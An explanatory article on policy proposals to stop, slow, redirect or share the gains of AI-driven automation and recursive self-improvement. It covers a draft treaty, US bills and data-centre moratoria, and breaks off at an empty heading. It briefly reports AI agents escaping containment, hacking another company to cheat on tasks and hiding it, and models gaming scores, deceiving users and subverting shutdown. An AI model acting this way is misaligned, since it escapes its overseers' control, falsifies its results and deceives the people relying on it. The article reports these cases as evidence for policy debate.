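# Pausing, Slowing or Steering AI-Driven Automation: The Policy Proposals and the Arguments over Them

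## What AI-driven automation is and where policy can act on it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. For most of its history, it was limited to work that someone could write down as a fixed procedure, such as weaving a pattern or adding a column of figures. Present-day AI systems learn from examples, so they can also do work that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as drafting a contract or finding the fault in a long program. They have also begun to do some of the work of building better AI. Proposed policies range from a legal ban on further development to the removal of every obstacle to it. They also act at different stages, since a limit on training can delay or prevent a system, while a tax on AI profits changes who gains from one that already exists.

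### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation mostly count tasks rather than jobs, because a job consists of many tasks and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The standard American reference is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations by the tasks and skills they involve.

The AI researcher's job is a useful example because it is central to much of the policy debate. The research institute Epoch AI pointed out that O\*NET's nearest entry is too broad to be useful, since its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and two co-authors therefore divided the job into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training,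 analysing the results and communicating them. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A 3 means that AI does large pieces under close direction while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. They acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective.

Automation is very uneven within this one occupation. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated how often its agents (AI systems that carry out many-step work on a computer) succeed at researchers' tasks without human help. For August to mid-October 2026, it estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what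 the agents wrote. A researcher may thus have handed over the monitoring of a training run but still debate with colleagues which experiments should get computing power.

The effect on the researcher, or on any other worker, depends on the tasks left over. These take up more of the working day and limit how fast the whole job can be done, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If few people can do the remaining tasks, the worker may become more valuable, and economists call the technology labour-complementing. If the machine has taken the skilled part and almost anyone can do the rest, the technology is labour-replacing, even if the job title stays the same.

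A high score on a test of work tasks is therefore weak evidence about jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI test on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts while the effects on the economy remained muted. Such tests need clearly defined tasks with checkable answers, but jobs also include a good deal of other work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead asked workers to judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations. Across more than 3,000 text-based tasks and 17,000 evaluations, they found that capability rose gradually over a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges on small sets of them. The results are preliminary and exclude physical work, but a gradual, broad rise would give workers and governments some warning.

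### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. A developer trains such a model by running a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The developer may then release the model to customers. Training and using a model both require compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

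Compute matters to policy for two reasons. First, more compute has reliably produced more capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence now supports these "scaling laws". Second, compute depends on physical chips that few companies make. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) describes a supply chain in which Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the chip market and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing. By Goldstein's figures, total AI chip capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022.

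Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A system could meet this definition whether or not it has experiences or wishes of its own. No such system exists yet. Some researchers expect one soon, mainly because AI may speed up its own development.

### How AI comes to build AI

Recursive self-improvement is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do a growing part of the work of designing and training their successors. It comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the fullest description from inside a company.

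The sequence begins with code. Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, and for the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots. After that, they had agents that could edit whole files and run the result. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. These figures are shares of the code, not of the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

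Next, AI runs experiments towards a goal that a person has set. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A more open-ended trial addressed an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could reach. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

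Choosing what to try is the harder part. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

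In the last step, an AI system would set the research direction, then design, train and test its successor without a person. No company reports having reached this step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

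OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave newer estimates of how much its agents finish unaided. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. As EconoTimes noted, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise cannot be attributed to better agents alone.

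None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying that question at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

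A doubling of the overall rate of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which use compute more efficiently. If total progress doubles while the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from methods must more than double. Cotra estimates that it rises 2.5 to 3 times, and works with 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute does not change, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's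 guess to about ten times. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give only about a threefold rise in labour, before the allowance for harder ideas.

Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether the process will feed on itself from here. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, has compounding acceleration leading to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, with compute as another limit, and Anthropic says the trend could stall, though it thinks this unlikely. After Anthropic's June publication, Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who dismissed the talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train".

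### Two families of harm

One set of harms is economic. People may lose work, pay or bargaining power. Employees have bargaining power because their employer needs them, and a capable substitute reduces that need even if nobody is dismissed. Amodei fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, and adds that income alone would not replace the purpose and agency people find in work. Researchers still disagree about how much displacement AI has caused so far.

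The other family concerns safety and includes two problems, loss of control and misuse, that call for different remedies. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Misuse means that the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives a 2026 example of each. In the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on their assigned tasks, and concealed what they had done. Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

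Recursive self-improvement matters especially for control. Anthropic is concerned that small faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Both concerns are about future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low, though those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

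The two families of risk can occur separately. A perfectly obedient model could still put translators out of work, and a model could help someone design a pathogen without replacing any employees.

### Four things policy can change

**Pace** is how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. A government or company can slow it by limiting compute or halting training, but the effect depends on what the limit covers. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to training work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

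**Direction** is which technologies get built. Taxes, research funding and rules can favour tools that raise the value of human work, which economists call steering. The same instruments can favour protective technologies, such as defences against cyberattacks, over dangerous ones. This is usually called differential technology development.

**Conditions of release** determine what a developer must show before others may use a model. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, modeled on aviation safety, and would let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A company may use a model to help develop its successor long before offering that model to anyone else, and whether such a rule covers this internal use depends on how the law defines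 deployment.

**Distribution** concerns who receives the gains. Policies include a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies and capital accounts that give every citizen a share in the returns. Wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, is a more limited measure.

The main positions in the debate differ in which of these they would change first.

| Position | Acts mainly on | Intended effect | Harm mainly in view |
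|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pace | No more capable models for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met | Loss of control, misuse |
| Slow | Pace | Capability grows slowly enough for safeguards to keep up | Loss of control, misuse |
| Redirect | Direction | More labour-complementing technology | Lost work and bargaining power |
| Share the gains | Distribution | Automation proceeds and the public receives part of the proceeds | Lost income |
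| Safety and defence first | Direction, conditions of release | Protective technology arrives before the dangers it answers | Loss of control, misuse |
| Full speed | Pace, conditions of release | Fewer obstacles to building and selling AI | Benefits delayed, ground lost to rivals |

Few people hold only one of these positions. Amodei's June essay combined release testing with income support and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. The tax incentives would slow job losses without slowing AI. By September he was also calling for slower development of frontier AI, as were the heads of OpenAI and xAI.

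## Stop development until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of a halt want companies to stop building more capable AI and to resume only when there is good evidence that they can do so safely. Some propose a pause, which ends after a fixed time or once stated conditions are met. Others propose a ban, a legal prohibition that may not include a process for lifting it. Several proposals combine a ban on superintelligence with a pause on the frontier models that could lead to it.

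### The case for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest versions of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument begins with training, which sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Nobody can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training, and nobody can edit them to give the model a chosen goal. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," they write, and they say this includes regulators.

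Supporters of a halt argue that if companies cannot solve easier problems with today's models, they are unlikely to control a far more capable system in time. Users can still word a request so that a model produces what its developer tried to block. Models also exploit loopholes in the way developers score them, and deceive users despite efforts to prevent it.

The argument also depends on a failure being permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, mass unemployment or even new biological weapons. But an AI that permanently took power from people would leave them no chance to learn from the mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents, but the hardest problems with AI may appear only in systems whose failures people could not recover from.

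Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they build it, because critics cannot demonstrate the danger without building the system themselves. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

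The argument depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a personal estimate. Nuclear engineers can test components and count past failures, but no such record exists for superintelligent systems. Still, a sceptic would need a very low estimate to avoid the conclusion, because even at 1% the risk would be tens of times larger than the nuclear risks in the comparison.

A more promising reply is that AI could do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call this an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. Anthropic's supervision trial is some evidence that such research can go well, but people wrote its scoring rules, so it doesn't show whether AI can solve safety problems that nobody knows how to score.

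### From six months to two conditions

The demand for a halt first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test that a developer would have to pass before resuming, and the companies kept training.

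The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, rather than for a fixed period. The halt would cover any model that had more than a trillion parameters (weights), took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would approve large training runs and deployments under a treaty signed by every UN member. PauseAI accepts that the control problem may have no solution, in which case the halt would never end.

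In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Senator Bernie Sanders later used both the letter and the statement to support a bill on data centres, according to the bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

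The statement is narrower than the letter because it is aimed at a kind of system that does not yet exist, so a person could sign it and still want companies to train the next ordinary model. But it is more demanding in that it has no end date. It also leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus and how much public support would be enough.

Polls could measure public support, the statement's second condition, but the available figures are a poor guide. PauseAI put American support for a pause at 64% to 69% in 2024, without giving the wording of the questions. The wording matters a great deal because someone who favours a six-month pause may oppose a permanent ban, and someone who wants proof of safety may not want to stop work in the meantime. The figures also predate the incidents and rapid progress of 2026. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers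 public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but finds little data for most other countries.

### A draft treaty, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues drafted a fifteen-article agreement setting out what such a prohibition would require. The parties would agree not to develop superintelligence, defined in the draft as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that ability before a model exists, the draft limits things that inspectors can measure. Anyone who trains a model beyond those limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

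The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could later join. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

**Training.** The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but could not train them further with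 more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better methods extract more capability from the same compute, so a fixed limit slows progress without stopping it. By one estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer training at the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and, after two, a model that would have taken 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2025.

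A limit on training is of little use if governments do not know who has the chips. The draft would give each country 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, they would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A data centre with 100,000 of them would pass 10<sup>24</sup> in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously.

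The draft also restricts research into methods that would weaken the compute limit. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, spread training over many small sites, and design or manufacture AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as unavoidable. The compute needed falls steadily each year, and a single invention can also cut it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. A new approach that needed little compute could make the training limits irrelevant.

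Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person had discovered it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. To enforce the AI restrictions, governments would interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

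This part of the plan also gives governments new powers over scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think the race carries a greater one, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison depends on the prediction that someone will soon build a superintelligence and manage to control it. A reader who doubts the prediction will see no benefit that justifies the surveillance.

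The draft treaty mostly limits training and lets people keep using the models they have. This rests on an August 2025 judgment that the models of the time could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. That judgment came with a warning that AI able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on use, which would be more intrusive. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now do a substantial part of that research, so a treaty signed today would probably have to govern what existing models do inside the permitted data centres.

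**States outside the treaty.** Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their plan depends on reaching every country. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, while members that accepted monitoring could keep both. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the draft forbids using the attack as a pretext for regime change or taking territory.

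Members that break the rules would face the same measures. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, as a reason for making withdrawal so hard. The threat is much less credible against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, because if either withdrew and kept its chips, the other members would have to consider attacking a nuclear power.

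**Stages.** No government is ready to sign such a treaty, so an appendix sketches one possible route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and notify each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before the full treaty took effect. During the halt, researchers would work on control, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power. The last stage is the safe development of superintelligence.

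The early steps would be useful even without the treaty. But they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime, and the draft argues that a halt has to come before such a model exists.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving control problems and would have to agree that their methods work. Governments would need strong safeguards against misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues do not explain in the draft how anyone would establish that these conditions hold.

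Past treaties offer little help. Finke examined the exit terms of eight international arrangements on weapons and the environment, including the START nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None specified an achievement that would end the arrangement. The exit terms mostly set out how a country may leave while the original problem persists. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", and many countries still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

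Finke then graded seven conditions for raising a limit on training compute, using four criteria. One is accuracy, which means that a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it without becoming safer. Another is verifiability, which means that all the parties can tell whether the condition holds. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves to each state and whether it has worked in earlier agreements.

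| Way of deciding | Accuracy | Verifiability | State freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
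| Agree on conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the halt preparing to advance rapidly as soon as it ended. If ending the halt required a period without incidents, a clean record might show only that the systems allowed during the halt were weak, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. If it required a global AI project, any indispensable participant could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

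Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, and it is the closest to the 2025 statement's demand for scientific consensus. But someone must decide what counts as progress. An expert council could estimate the chance of extinction with and without the limit, though governments may not accept its estimate or may care more about other harms. The condition could instead require solutions to specific technical problems, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, but many developers consider such proofs infeasible.

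A practical test could also make a system seem safer than it is. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends choosing the conditions later. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

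The recommendation makes an agreement easier to sign, since no state has to accept a permanent limit or another body's judgement. But it gives up part of the original argument for a halt, because parties that failed to agree on what safety requires could end the limit without anyone having shown that further development was safe. A treaty that kept the burden of proof on developers would have to stay in force after such a disagreement, which would give states that wanted the benefits of AI more reason to leave or cheat.

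### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent attempt to put a halt into national law is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

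The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Unlike the 2025 statement, it sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Because the pause depends on the regulator's readiness, it could end long before anyone had solved the control problem. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

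A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and the sponsors accused them of taking no meaningful steps to do so. The charge is too sweeping, because OpenAI had restricted its Astra models in August, though this had limited effect on its training work overall.

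The sponsors' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than outperforming the best experts at virtually everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra, a model already on sale, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI with roughly human ability in every cognitive field. If it does, it would also meet the bill's second definition of superintelligence.

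The bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The bill's announcement said the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and cited recent cases in which AI systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies' computers.

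The sponsors cite the behaviour of existing systems as the reason to legislate. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control," Casar said in the announcement. The summary also includes a milder remedy than prohibition, under which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. That would answer part of Schlangen's objection if developers could remove such abilities reliably. Removing them would not save a model that met the broad definition of superintelligence, because the agency would have to supervise its destruction.

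The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would not have to define human-level ability for such a ban, but they would still have to decide how much help from AI a research team may use.

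### Data-centre moratoria

Another way to slow AI is to stop building the data centres it runs on. Sanders introduced a national bill to do this, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

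New York has the only statewide moratorium on data centre construction in force. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. According to the law firm Linklaters, the order suspends state environmental permits for one year for data centres that use or could use 50 megawatts or more. Quartz (2026) reported that it applies to permits that officials have discretion to refuse and exempts smaller facilities, such as those serving hospitals and universities. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), a member of Hochul's staff indicated that a large project in Genesee County could be affected if it lacked such a permit.

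The state's legislature had already passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. The Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Its one-year moratorium would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The bill would also require environmental assessments, new electricity and water rates and labour protections (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It had not yet reached the governor on 2 December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026), so only the executive order has legal force.

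Other states have done less. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. Arizona enacted a three-year moratorium in June, but only on new sales tax breaks for data centres, so companies can still build them.

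These measures do little to slow frontier AI. New York has hardly any large data centres, as Izaguirre (2026) noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, although by May companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new ones to its grid. Those companies can build in another state. The order's threshold also has little to do with dangerous training, because the order is meant to protect the environment and the electricity supply. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them even if half the power went to cooling and other equipment. That is enough to pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in roughly eight hours.

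A national moratorium on building data centres would prevent companies from avoiding the ban by moving to another state, and it would slow the growth of American computing capacity. It would also hold back hospitals, retailers and anyone else who wanted to use existing models more widely. Developers could still train new models in the data centres they already have, and they could still find better methods.

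## Slow the frontier without stopping it

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Companies keep training better models, but a rule or an agreement limits how soon they can take the next step or sets what they must show before taking it. A pause would bar them from training more capable models at all. Amodei favours pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology.

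Slowing and pausing can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a company may not train its next model until it proves its safeguards work, and it cannot prove this, it has in effect paused. The difference is clearer when people disagree about safety. A halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would stay in place until enough of those people were satisfied, while most pacing proposals would let development continue at the permitted speed.

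### The July statement

In June 2026, AI companies began asking for a way to slow AI development. Anthropic said the world should have the option, and OpenAI followed about a week later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work fell behind, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

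In late July, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). The signatories say that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore want the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that a coordinated slowdown would require.

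The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not name a level of capability at which a slowdown should start, say how long it should last or propose a way to enforce it. These omissions made the statement easy to sign for people who disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

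akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on 28 July, shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. The total passed 1,200 within a day or so. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Support was much stronger at the top. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and several of Anthropic's co-founders. xAI was conspicuously absent.

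The signatures are better evidence about the people who run AI research than about the whole workforce, because about 96% of employees at the three companies had not signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company can endorse research into pacing tools without delaying any models, so the signatures and endorsements are weak evidence of how much the companies would give up.

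The headline refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But whatever one company does, the other gains by going faster, so both race. A promise to slow down changes this only if each company can see whether the other is keeping its promise and would lose something by breaking its own. That is why the signatories ask for tools before asking for a slowdown.

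Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff drafted the treaty described above, thought the statement's wording much too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its potential to improve commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain AI once it was seriously improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understates the danger but defended its vagueness as necessary to attract so many signatures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the claims behind the statement and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, the premise the signatories most need.

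### Amodei's three steps

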